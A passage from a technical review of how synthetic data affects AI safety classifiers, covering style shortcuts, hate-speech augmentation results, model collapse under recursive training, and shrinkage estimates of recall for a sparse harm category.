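
Δ₀ depends on the classifier, so it changes during training. The method works if Δ₀ is close to Δ₁ for every classifier that training might produce. The synthetic texts can be unrealistic as long as the generator's distortions change the losses of both classes equally. The method's objective also weights the two classes equally, so the developer still has to correct for the base rate afterward.

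Lyu and colleagues tested the correction on ultrasound images of 9,012 hearts, of which 1,246 had severe dysfunction. They used SMOTE to generate synthetic numerical features of the images, then pulled each synthetic point toward its class average at five strengths, from none to severe. With ordinary SMOTE, the correction made no significant difference. When they added any distortion, the correction lowered the test loss in all 20 repetitions, and at the strongest setting the loss fell from 0.582 to 0.563. But they applied the same distortion to both classes, so the experiment shows that the correction helps when its central assumption is roughly true, not how often that assumption holds.

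A generator's style can make the assumption false even when one model writes both classes. The table gives two hypothetical cases. In the first, the generator makes harmful texts more clearly harmful and safe texts more clearly safe. In the second, it gives both classes a style that the classifier has learned to associate with harm.

| Effect of the generator | Score of harmful text, real → synthetic | Δ₁ | Score of safe text, real → synthetic | Δ₀ |
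|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes each class clearer | 60% → 90% | 0.41 | 40% → 10% | 0.41 |
| Adds a style associated with harm | 50% → 90% | 0.59 | 10% → 50% | −0.59 |

The correction is exactly right in the first case, but in the second it has the wrong sign and doubles the error. The formula subtracts the loss on synthetic safe texts, so training can reduce the corrected loss by scoring those texts as more harmful, which strengthens the shortcut. Using the same texts as ordinary training examples with a safe label would weaken the shortcut.

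The assumption is even less plausible when the harmful and safe texts are generated differently, for example when an uncensored model writes the harmful ones and a commercial model the safe ones. A single safety-trained model may also soften harmful texts and leave safe ones alone. Casula had three models paraphrase posts from a hate speech dataset, and annotators then relabeled 1,000 paraphrases from each model, half of them from hateful originals. Almost half of these paraphrases no longer matched the original post's label, mostly because hateful posts had become harmless. Some of the mismatches reflect disagreement between annotators, but paraphrasing clearly distorted the hateful posts more than the others.

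An uncensored generator may reduce this imbalance. Chu and colleagues used such models in the rewriting test described earlier, and OpenAI's moderation classifier still flagged 92% of the rewrites as harmful. This isn't directly comparable with Casula's result, because a classifier rather than people judged the rewrites. The developer in the invented example could also measure the distortion on another harm category that has ample real data. Both categories would have the same label, so a shared style would at least shift the loss in the same direction.

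### Results on real test sets

Despite these problems, synthetic training data can improve detection of real abuse. Casula tested this extensively, although the generators, from GPT-2 to Mixtral, are now several generations old. The gains were largest when real data was scarce. In one of the better cases, a classifier trained on 500 real posts scored a macro F1 of 0.716 when tested on a different dataset. Adding posts generated by GPT-2 raised this to between 0.752 and 0.798, but oversampling the real posts instead raised it to 0.823. With 2,000 real posts, generated posts rarely made a significant difference.

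Another of Casula's experiments comes close to a test by harm category, because it reports results for each group targeted by the hate. It started with 1,000 real posts and, in most settings, added about 30,000 new ones. The simplest way to make new posts was to edit the real ones by swapping in synonyms or randomly inserting, moving or deleting words. The figures are F1 scores for detecting hateful posts in a real test set.

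| Target of hate | Nothing added | Real posts repeated | Word edits | Best of 16 generated sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.758 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.567 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.798 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.574 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.791 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.604 |

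Generated posts improved detection for every target, by up to 9 points. Random word edits did better for every target except age, which had the fewest posts, even though the comparison used the best of 16 results for generation. Combining the two methods worked slightly better than either alone, and the best combination raised the overall F1 for hateful posts to 0.722, compared with 0.714 for word edits.

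It is unclear what the classifiers learned from the generated posts. In four of the 16 settings, annotators judged none of the 70 sampled posts realistic. Three of those sets still raised the overall F1 for hateful posts, from 0.652 to between 0.682 and 0.700, and no generated set did better than 0.700. A better score on real data therefore does not prove that the synthetic examples were realistic. The changed base rate may explain part of the gain. About a quarter of the original corpus is hateful, compared with nearly half of most of the augmented sets, so the classifiers probably flagged more posts. But the base rate can't explain all of it, because the fourth unrealistic set was just as balanced and brought no gain.

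Casula also trained classifiers only on paraphrases of about 30,000 real posts. On test posts from the original dataset, macro F1 fell from 0.811 to between 0.754 and 0.772, depending on the generator. On a different dataset, it rose from 0.507 to between 0.675 and 0.687. Casula suggests that the paraphrases added variety in wording. The gain may also have come from paraphrases that became harmless but kept a hateful label, which would have taught the classifier to flag more posts. In a smaller version of the experiment, a classifier trained on the original posts had an F1 of only 0.26 for abusive posts in the second dataset, so it probably missed most of them. A lower threshold for flagging posts might have produced some of the same gain.

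Filtering the paraphrases removed most of that gain. When Casula discarded those whose labels didn't match the predictions of a classifier trained on the real posts, the hateful share fell from 26% to between 2% and 4%. Macro F1 on the original dataset recovered to just above 0.80, but on the other dataset it dropped to between 0.525 and 0.539.

The paraphrases could also teach a classifier a shortcut that does more harm than a drop in F1. Paraphrasing changed the words most typical of hateful posts from slurs to neutral terms such as "woman" and "homosexual". Casula warns that a classifier could learn to associate these terms with hate and might then flag harmless posts by or about the people it was supposed to protect.

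The more recent evidence is also mixed. *Baszta* reported a large gain from a small number of synthetic instructions, though their style matched the benchmark's. The activation steering study found little benefit from adding synthetic responses to ample real data. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites work on financial text in which each additional batch of GPT-4 examples helped less. The developer in the invented example would learn the most by removing the synthetic examples from one harm category at a time and measuring recall on real cases in that category.

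### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy for a style shortcut is to have the same generator also write safe counterparts to its harmful examples, like the harmless twins in *HaloGuard 1.0*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the Anthropic system that inspired HaloGuard, used one model to write both harmful and harmless outputs for each synthetic input.

Paired examples alone don't remove the shortcut if the developer also adds a lot of real safe text. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 synthetic harmful examples and their 1,000 safe counterparts, along with 20 real harmful cases and 9,000 real safe texts. Half of the synthetic texts are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the real ones. The odds of harm are 450 times as high for synthetic text as for real text, so the generator's style still strongly predicts harm.

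To remove it, the developer has to balance the data by source, so that the harmful share is the same in real and synthetic text. Here that would mean either giving each real harmful case 450 times the weight of a real safe text or discarding all but 20 of the real safe texts. The heavy weighting lets a few unusual cases dominate, and discarding so many safe texts would probably increase false alarms. A compromise is to keep 1,000 real safe texts and count each real harmful case five times, which reduces the factor from 450 to 10.

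Fomin tried seven ways of closing the gap between familiar and unseen datasets, including several kinds of reweighting and balancing. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 points, and some reduced it. This is discouraging, but it isn't a close test of source balancing, because no weighting can balance a dataset that contains only one class. Paired examples also have a limit. *HaloGuard 1.0* cites 2020 work by Kaushik and colleagues, who edited documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions, and vice versa, so paired examples should supplement ordinary ones rather than replace them.

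Adjusting the threshold requires no new training and is the right remedy for a false base rate, but it can't repair a bad ranking. If the classifier scores real harmful messages below many safe ones because they lack the generator's style, a lower threshold will catch them only by flagging many safe messages too. The threshold is also hard to set from 20 real cases. If the developer picks one that catches 18 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from about 70% to 97%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the developer chose the threshold on the same cases.

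None of these remedies shows whether the classifier has learned the harm. One check is to train it on the output of some generators and test it on the output of another. The test set can be large, and a sharp fall in recall would suggest that the classifier had learned something specific to the generators in its training data. A small fall is less informative, because generators share many quirks.

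A test on real cases is better, but the developer must keep the test cases out of both the generator's prompt and the training data. Otherwise the classifier trains on rewrites of the cases it is tested on. With 20 real cases, the developer could set aside four, generate examples from the other 16, train a classifier and test it on the four, then repeat with a different four until every case has been tested once. This takes five rounds of generation and training and still yields only 20 results. As with the 20 pairs of originals and rewrites, only a very large improvement over a classifier trained without synthetic examples would be statistically significant.

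## What happens when models are trained on generated data repeatedly

The developer in the invented example has filled the sparse category only once. The next version of the dataset might start from those generated cases, or from the output of a model trained on them. Each round keeps the gaps from earlier rounds and can add more. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on successive generations of model output.

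In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. They trace both stages to three kinds of error. A finite sample leaves some cases out, a model may be too simple to represent the data (as when a single bell curve has to fit two separate clusters), and the training procedure may not find the best model. Only the sampling error disappears with enough data.

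### How sampling removes rare cases

Suppose a generator reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly, so that sampling is the only source of error. A category makes up 0.1% of the real data. The chance that 1,000 random draws contain none of it is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%.

If a round of generated data contains no examples of a category, a generator trained on that data never produces the category, so it can't return unless someone adds new real data. For a category that makes up 0.1% of the generator's output, the chance of losing it in one round of 10,000 draws is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

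The larger sample gives less protection over many rounds. After the first round, the category's share is whatever the sample happened to contain, and the next sample can raise or lower it again. If each generator trains only on a sample from the one before, the approximate chance that the category has disappeared is:

| Examples per round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
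| 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |

At a fixed sample size, the chance of losing the category approaches 99.9% over many rounds. If the sample doubled every round, starting from 1,000, the chance of ever losing it would be about 45%.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analyzed the same process for a simple language model. Let S be the chance that two random outputs are identical. When a model learns from n examples, two of its outputs trace back to the same example with probability 1/n. Otherwise they match as often as two outputs of the previous model. So after m rounds

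S_m = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) S_{m−1}, which gives 1 − S_m = (1 − 1/n)^m (1 − S_0).

One measure of overall diversity is the chance that two outputs differ. With n examples, it shrinks by a fraction 1/n each round. Over ten rounds with 1,000 examples, it falls by only 1%, while a category that starts at 0.1% of the data has an 84% chance of disappearing. A developer who tracked only overall diversity could easily miss that loss.

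Unlike a perfect copier, a real language model can write a kind of case that was missing from its latest training set, especially if it learned about such cases in pre-training. The calculation therefore shows how sampling alone can remove a category, but not how quickly a particular model will lose one.

### The experiments of 2024

Shumailov and his coauthors tested the effect on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token block of that text with 64 new tokens, and fine-tuned the next model on the result. They repeated this for up to nine generations. Models trained only on generated text got worse at predicting real text, though they still learned part of the task. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the experiment, the models'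 perplexity (a measure of prediction error) leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

When every new training set included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. But those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the decline was small.

Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected if rare cases were being lost. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. The models generated text using beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so probably made the narrowing worse.

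Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar chains with image models, using 70,000 photographs of faces and 60,000 handwritten digits. They measured quality (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and coverage (the share of real images that resemble a generated one). They call coverage "recall", but it is different from a classifier's recall. When each model trained only on generated images, both measures fell within five generations. Sampling more conservatively, as developers often do to get better-looking images, kept quality up but made coverage fall faster.

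Adding the same real images to every generation's training data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Adding fresh real images each time could stop it. The distance from the real data then settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and generated data, not on how good the first model was. In simulations, adding a moderate amount of generated data worked better than using fresh real data alone, because the generated data carried information from real data used in earlier rounds. The tolerable ratio of generated to real data was highest when real data was scarce. This is encouraging for sparse categories, but only those that receive new real cases.

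### Missing cases and wrong labels

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, calculated how losing rare cases limits later models. They assumed that the i-th most common kind of case has a frequency proportional to i^−β. A generator trained on T₀ real examples then learns roughly the T₀^(1/β) most common kinds. With β = 1.5 and constants ignored, 1,000 examples cover about 100 kinds and 8,000 cover about 400. If the next model trains on T generated examples, its error on real data is roughly

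T^−c + T₀^−c, where c = 1 − 1/β.

More generated data shrinks the first term but not the second, so improvement stops. After n generations the second term is n times as large. The researchers found a similar leveling-off in Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and in a model trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The generated arithmetic data lacked the rare divisors, and a model trained on it failed to learn some of them.

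In this theory, any constant share of real data eventually restores progress, although the delay is inversely proportional to that share. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), however, concluded that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that larger training sets stop improving the model. Its theory concerns linear regression. Suppose the real labels follow weights w, the synthetic labels follow w + δ, and a share p of the data is synthetic. With unlimited data the model learns w + pδ, so an error proportional to p²δ² remains. At 1% synthetic data, this error is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, which may be too small to matter. At 98%, as in the invented category, it is 96% of the error from training on synthetic data alone.

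The two theories differ on how much real data helps because they assume different faults in the synthetic data. *A Tale of Tails* assumes that the generated examples are correct but incomplete, so real examples can fill the gaps. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes that the synthetic labels are systematically wrong, which keeps biasing the model however much data it gets. Synthetic harm data can have both faults, since refusals leave some cases out and paraphrasing can make a harmful text harmless without changing its label.

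Seddik and colleagues also asked how much synthetic data a chain can tolerate if every generation reuses the same N real examples and adds n synthetic ones from the previous model. They concluded that n should be exponentially smaller than N. However, their theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and a very strict one. With a million real examples and 600 possible outputs, it guarantees that the absolute changes in the outputs' probabilities sum to less than 0.1 only if n is at most five.

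A simpler argument gives a limit of about 52,000 synthetic examples. Synthetic examples make up n/(N + n) of the training data, and two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so the change cannot exceed 2n/(N + n). The exponential limit therefore comes from the proof method, not the training process. When the researchers tested a small language model on Shakespeare's text, successive models trained only on synthetic text drifted further from the first one, while mixing in real text kept them stable.

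### Replacing old data or adding to it

Many of these results assume that each generation's data replaces all earlier data. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers usually add synthetic data to what they already have. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, Gerstgrasser's team found in experiments that average loss on real data grows without limit when data is replaced but not when it accumulates, and other researchers later proved this mathematically. When data accumulates, the loss can stay bounded even if the real share of the data shrinks toward zero.

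Accumulation also helps in the sampling example. If the first 1,000 real examples include the 0.1% category, it stays in the pool, so the chance that it is absent after ten rounds remains 37% instead of rising to 84%. But accumulation cannot supply a kind of case that the original sample missed.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in average loss, unlimited growth in average loss, and the disappearance of rare data. In one of Alemohammad's face experiments, which accumulated data, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues considered this collapse because the models had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the models stopped getting worse.

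Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that the catastrophic outcomes require unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all real data after each generation. They add that collapse through repeated sampling can be extremely slow, because the expected number of rounds until every output is identical grows in proportion to the amount of data. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

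This is a good reply to fears about large models trained on the whole web, the setting they chose, but it is much less reassuring for a sparse category. With 20 examples per round, the formula above implies that diversity halves in about 14 rounds. They also expect models to lose some rare data even under realistic conditions, though they don't know how much or how fast. They knew of no work connecting accumulation to outcomes other than average loss, so the best-known reassuring result doesn't cover the outcome that matters most for a rare harm.

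### Filtering by a verifier

Recent work has focused on verifiers, which are models or rules that decide which synthetic examples to keep. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset beat unfiltered synthetic data and, in some settings, the full human-written dataset. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that the benefit depends on the amount of synthetic data and on the verifier's bias and selectivity.

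That bias is a particular risk when real data is scarce. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that compare synthetic examples with a small, unrepresentative set of real ones. These verifiers kept examples similar to that set and discarded rare kinds that mattered elsewhere. The researchers proved that this filtering speeds up collapse. Combining references from several data holders, without sharing the raw data, reduced the loss of diversity.

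A filter can remove cases much faster than chance does. Suppose 40% of the real cases in a category are oblique, and a judge model keeps half of the oblique synthetic cases but 90% of the overt ones. If each generator copies the proportions in its training data, the oblique share falls to 27% after one round and 3% after five. Mixing in real data with the original proportions limits the decline. The oblique share settles at about 29% if half of every training set is real, and at about 8% if a tenth is real.

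### How a safety category could enter a chain

None of these studies measured collapse by harm category. They used faces, digits, general text and simulated data, so applying their results to safety datasets requires some inference.

A single round of filling is not model collapse. In the invented example, none of the 1,000 generated cases has gone back into a generator, so any faults in them have not yet compounded. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text did not necessarily harm a language model, although textbook-style synthetic text often did.

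Suppose the developer starts a chain by picking 20 of the 1,000 generated cases at random as seeds for the next version. On average, about seven of the 20 original seeds will have no descendants among them. After another round, about ten will have none. The developer can prevent this by returning to the original seeds each time. Prevention is harder when teams borrow from one another, because a public dataset may contain generated cases that nobody has marked as such. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for instance, takes many of its style anchors from other safety datasets. If some of those anchors are synthetic, the new prompts may copy an older generator's style.

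Models can be trained repeatedly on generated labels even when every text is real. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work on how model outputs can re-enter later datasets as annotations and amplify distortions. Suppose an old safety classifier catches 60% of the real harmful cases in a category, and the developer uses its labels to train a successor. If each new classifier catches 95% of the harmful cases its predecessor caught and no others, the fifth successor's recall is only 46%. Yet each successor has 95% recall when the developer tests it against its predecessor's labels. A model trained on another model's predictions can sometimes outperform it, so this decline is not inevitable.

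New real cases may also give less protection than they did in the image experiments if the developer finds them by searching for content that an old classifier scores highly, because each search tends to miss the same kinds of abuse.

### Detecting the loss of a category

Average loss hardly changes when a model gets worse on a rare category. If the average loss is 2.000 and the loss on a category that makes up 0.1% of the data rises from 2 to 4, the average rises to only 2.002. A slight improvement on common cases would hide the increase.

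Counting the examples in each category can also mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing, with random noise added to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the typical bags less typical. Similarly, a judge model might count as many self-harm examples as before even though borderline cases had replaced clear ones.

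Zhang, Du and Luhan also tried to predict such losses without running the whole chain. They trained models for single rounds from different starting mixtures and combined the results. For nine of the ten kinds of model tested on two-dimensional data, the average error in predicted risk after six rounds was 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, whose behavior changed from round to round. A developer could use a similar method to choose how much real data to include, but would need to test it on text first.

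The most direct way to check a safety classifier is to measure its recall in each harm category on a fixed set of real cases that the developer keeps out of every generation's seeds and training data. The equivalent measure for the generator is coverage, the share of those real cases that have a close match among the generated ones. In a simulation with 25 clusters of data, Alemohammad and colleagues found that coverage tracked the loss of clusters more smoothly than overall variance did.

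With only 20 real cases, both checks would again detect only a very large change. A developer who reserved all 20 for the checks would have none left to use as seeds.

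## Estimating a small category from related data

When a category has only 20 real cases, a developer can reduce the random error in the estimate by also using related data, which statisticians call borrowing strength. The developer in the invented example can borrow from the classifier's results on the 11 other harm categories or on the 1,000 synthetic cases. Either source can bias the estimate, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give it.

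### Shrinking several estimates at once

In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a formula that beats the obvious way of estimating several quantities together. Suppose p quantities each have one measurement, X₁ to X_p, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the expected total squared error is then p. James and Stein multiplied every measurement by

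1 − (p − 2) / (X₁² + X₂² + … + X_p²),

which usually pulls them all toward zero. With three or more quantities, this lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, even if the quantities have nothing to do with one another. If the true values are all zero, the total falls from p to 2. If they are far from zero, the factor is close to 1 and little changes. Any other guess can take the place of zero, and statisticians often use the average of the measurements.

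Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on 18 baseball players. They predicted each player's batting average for the rest of the season from his average after 45 at-bats. The formula gave 79% of the weight to the group's average and 21% to the player's own. On the transformed scale they used, total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players.

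They also extended the method to groups of different sizes, using infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city's rate was 29% above the expected level, with a standard error of 30 points, and the method reduced the excess to 3.5%. Another's was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and the method reduced it to 19%. With harm categories of very uneven counts, the method would likewise adjust the estimates for the sparse ones most.

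### The formula for one category

The review by Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, sets out the model behind these results. A group's direct estimate y has sampling variance V. The true values of the groups vary around a mean μ with variance A. If V, A and μ are known, the best estimate for the group is

(1 − B)y + Bμ, where B = V / (V + A),

and its variance is V(1 − B). The group's own data count for less when they are noisy (large V) or when the groups are much alike (small A).

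Suppose the classifier's recall on the 11 other categories averages 85%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. For the sparse category, V is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012, and A is 0.08² = 0.0064. B is therefore 0.012/0.0184, or about 0.65, and the estimate is

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 85% ≈ 76%.

The standard error is √(0.012 × 0.35), or about 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 89%. This is narrower than the interval from the 20 cases alone, which runs from 39% to 78%.

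This interval is too narrow because it treats the mean and the spread as known. Eleven categories are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If recall is roughly normally distributed across categories, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 5.6 to 14 points, and the estimate would fall from 80% to 69% across that range.

The estimate also depends on the scale. Many statistical models work with log-odds instead of percentages, and a log-odds spread that equals 8 percentage points around 85% equals more than 8 points around 60%. The same calculation in log-odds gives an estimate of about 70%, with an interval of roughly 54% to 83%. Neither scale is obviously right, so a developer who reports 76% should also report the scale used.

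### The cost for an unusual category

Shrinkage lowers the total error over many groups, but it can raise the error for a particular one. If a category's true recall differs from the mean by d, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

(1 − B)²V + B²d².

This is less than V, the error of the direct estimate, only if d² < V + 2A. In the invented example, that means the category's true recall must be within about 16 points of the mean. If the true recall is 60%, it is 25 points from the mean, and the typical error of the shrunken estimate is about 17 points, compared with 11 for the direct estimate. The 95% interval would then contain the true recall only if the classifier caught nine or fewer of the 20 cases, which would happen about 13% of the time.

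Rare harms may well be unusual in this way. A classifier usually has few training examples of a sparse category, which is a reason to expect lower recall there than in categories with ample data. Shrinking the estimate toward the average of those categories would then hide the weakness the developer wants to find.

Efron and Morris included an outstanding hitter, Roberto Clemente, to test how shrinkage handles an unusual member of a group. He hit .400 at first and .346 over the rest of the season, but shrinkage predicted only .290. They show that for a single member of a group of k, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate can reach about k/4 times that of the direct estimate. They therefore limit how far shrinkage can move any estimate from the direct one. One version reduced the worst possible ratio of these errors from 4.60 to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the expected reduction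 in error, and it predicted .351 for Clemente.

A limit can also make an estimate worse. Another player, Thurman Munson, started at .178 and then hit .316, and the limit held his prediction at .218 when ordinary shrinkage would have given .244. In the invented example, a limit of one standard error would stop the estimate at about 71%, which would improve accuracy if the category is unusual but reduce it if the 20 cases were just unlucky.

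### Using predictors instead of a plain average

A developer who knows why some categories are harder can shrink toward a better target. In 1979, Fay and Herriot combined shrinkage with regression to estimate incomes in US places with fewer than 1,000 people. Their estimates had a smaller average error than either the survey samples or the county averages. The model is

direct estimate = value predicted from known features + real local difference + sampling error.

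The model shrinks each direct estimate toward the predicted value, and A becomes the variance of the local differences that the features don't explain. According to *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021), the US program that estimates county poverty uses this model.

For harm categories, a useful feature might be the share of oblique requests or the number of real training examples. Suppose such a feature predicts recall of 70% for the sparse category, with an unexplained spread of 5 points. The estimate becomes 68%, with an interval of about 59% to 77%. This is both narrower than the earlier interval and less dependent on the idea that the category is typical. But 11 categories can support only one or two features, and the regression has its own error, which these figures leave out. (The real–synthetic gap in the other categories could also serve as evidence, as the discussion of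 reporting uncertainty explains.)

One outlying category can also distort the estimates for all the others. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) warns that a large outlier inflates the estimate of A, the between-area variance, which can nearly eliminate shrinkage everywhere. If recall in one of the 11 categories dropped from 85% to 30%, the group's mean would fall to 80% and its standard deviation would rise to about 18 points. The sparse category's estimate would then be 65% instead of 76%, even though its own data had not changed.

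### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

A hierarchical model estimates the mean, the spread and every group's value together, so uncertainty about the mean and spread carries through to the group values. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for applying such models to AI evaluations. Its models use counts of successes and failures directly, which avoids a flaw in the simple formula. If the classifier had caught all 20 cases, that formula would set V to zero and not shrink the estimate at all.

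In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and its overall performance midway between the two. Pooling the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning.

The researchers also stress that their intervals are wider than the usual standard errors, but most of that difference comes from comparing a 95% interval with a single standard error. Coding has enough data of its own that borrowing from related data hardly changes the interval. The ordinary 95% formula gives about 44% to 50%, and their model gives 44% to 49%.

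It matters more when data are scarce, and they recommend the method for that case, citing evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their examples do not closely test that claim for a small category, because the smallest benchmark had 257 questions and the data they describe as scarce were ten attempts at each of 165 tasks.

With few cases, the prior assumptions also affect the estimate more. The prior in their first example strongly favors differences between domains of less than about 0.2 in log-odds, which is 2 or 3 percentage points near 85%. Thousands of answers easily outweighed it. If a developer with 20 cases fixed the standard deviation at 0.1, the sparse category's estimate would move from 60% to 84%, close to the group's average.

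The ten-attempt data illustrate another use of such models. AI agents usually passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them. A model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted much better than one without this variation. The 20 seeds in the invented example have a similar structure. If φ describes how tightly the beta distribution clusters around its mean, the correlation between two results from the same seed is 1/(φ + 1), so the earlier correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a φ of 4.

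Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, likewise separate the randomness in repeated runs from real differences between tasks. If a developer estimates a harmful-response rate by running 20 real requests 50 times each, the 1,000 answers greatly reduce the error from randomness between runs, but the developer still knows about only 20 requests.

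*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) presents the method closest to the sparse-category problem. It estimates language models' accuracy on topics with few questions by balancing each topic's own results against a regression on other topics. The combined estimates had substantially lower squared error than either source alone. Their intervals were narrower than those from direct estimates and still contained the truth about as often as they should. This is good evidence for borrowing across topics in general, but intervals that are accurate on average can still fail for an unusual topic, as the 13% figure above shows.

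*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On tests of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters of results. However, shrinkage automatically produces some stability, even when it pulls an estimate in the wrong direction.

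### Pooling real and synthetic cases

Synthetic examples also bring in information from outside the category. The generator learned about fraud, threats and self-harm from its training data, so its examples can contain information that the 20 seed examples do not. The developer can inspect the 11 other categories and see how much they vary, but usually can't inspect what the generator learned or check how well it fits this category.

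The crudest way to use the synthetic cases is to pool them with the real ones, which gives the 91% recall mentioned earlier. The usual formula gives an interval of about 90% to 93%. The real cases alone give an estimate of 60%, with an interval of 39% to 78% that lies entirely below the pooled one. The pooled interval is so narrow only because pooling treats the synthetic cases as unbiased and independent.

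### The best weight on synthetic data

A developer can instead choose the weight. Let r be recall on the real cases, with variance v_r, and s be recall on the synthetic ones, with variance v_s and bias b. If their random errors are independent, the combined estimate ws + (1 − w)r has an expected squared error of

w²(v_s + b²) + (1 − w)²v_r.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

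w(v_s + b²) = (1 − w)v_r, so w = v_r / (v_r + v_s + b²).

This is the shrinkage formula again, with v_s + b² in place of A. The bias of the synthetic data plays the same role as the spread between categories.

In the invented example, v_r is 0.012. The 1,000 synthetic cases are worth about 93 independent ones, so v_s is 0.92 × 0.08/93, or about 0.0008. The best weight then depends almost entirely on the bias:

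| Size of the bias | Weight on synthetic data | Combined recall | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 94% | 90% | 3 points |
| 5 points | 78% | 85% | 5 points |
| 10 points | 53% | 77% | 8 points |
| 20 points | 23% | 67% | 10 points |
| 32 points | 10% | 63% | 10 points |

The real cases alone have a typical error of 11 points. Adding synthetic data reduces this error a lot if their bias is small, but very little if it is large. In theory, the best weight never does worse than the real cases alone, but calculating it requires knowing the size of the bias. A developer who knew the bias exactly, including its direction, would subtract it. The formula is for the more common situation, when the developer can judge only the bias's likely size.

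Synthetic data alone give a more accurate estimate than the real cases only if their bias is below about 11 points, the break-even value from the earlier comparison, where v_s + b² equals v_r. The difference between the two scores estimates this bias, but its standard error is √(v_r + v_s), also about 11 points, so with 20 real cases we can estimate the bias only to within about 22 points either way.

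Collecting more real cases doesn't solve this problem, because it narrows the margin on the bias, 1.96√(v_r + v_s), but also lowers the break-even bias, √(v_r − v_s). The margin is always at least 1.96 times the break-even bias. Even if the real and synthetic scores were identical, the 95% interval for the bias would still include values large enough to make the synthetic data worse than the real data. Real cases from the same category can therefore show that the synthetic data are bad, as they probably do here, but establishing at that level of confidence that the synthetic data are better than the real cases requires evidence from another source.

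A developer could also estimate b² from the observed gap, by squaring it and subtracting v_r + v_s. The weight then simplifies to v_r divided by the squared gap, which is 0.012/0.1024, or 12%, and the combined recall is 64%. This estimate is unreliable when the gap is small by chance. If the scores were 80% and 89%, the formula would give the synthetic data nearly all the weight, although the true bias could easily be 20 points. James and Stein's theorem guarantees a lower total error only when estimating three or more quantities, so it doesn't cover a single category.

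All these calculations also assume that the errors in the real and synthetic scores are independent, which they are not if the 20 real cases were used to generate the synthetic ones. If those real cases happen to be easier to catch than most, their synthetic variations probably are too, so agreement between the scores is weaker evidence that either is right.

### Power priors

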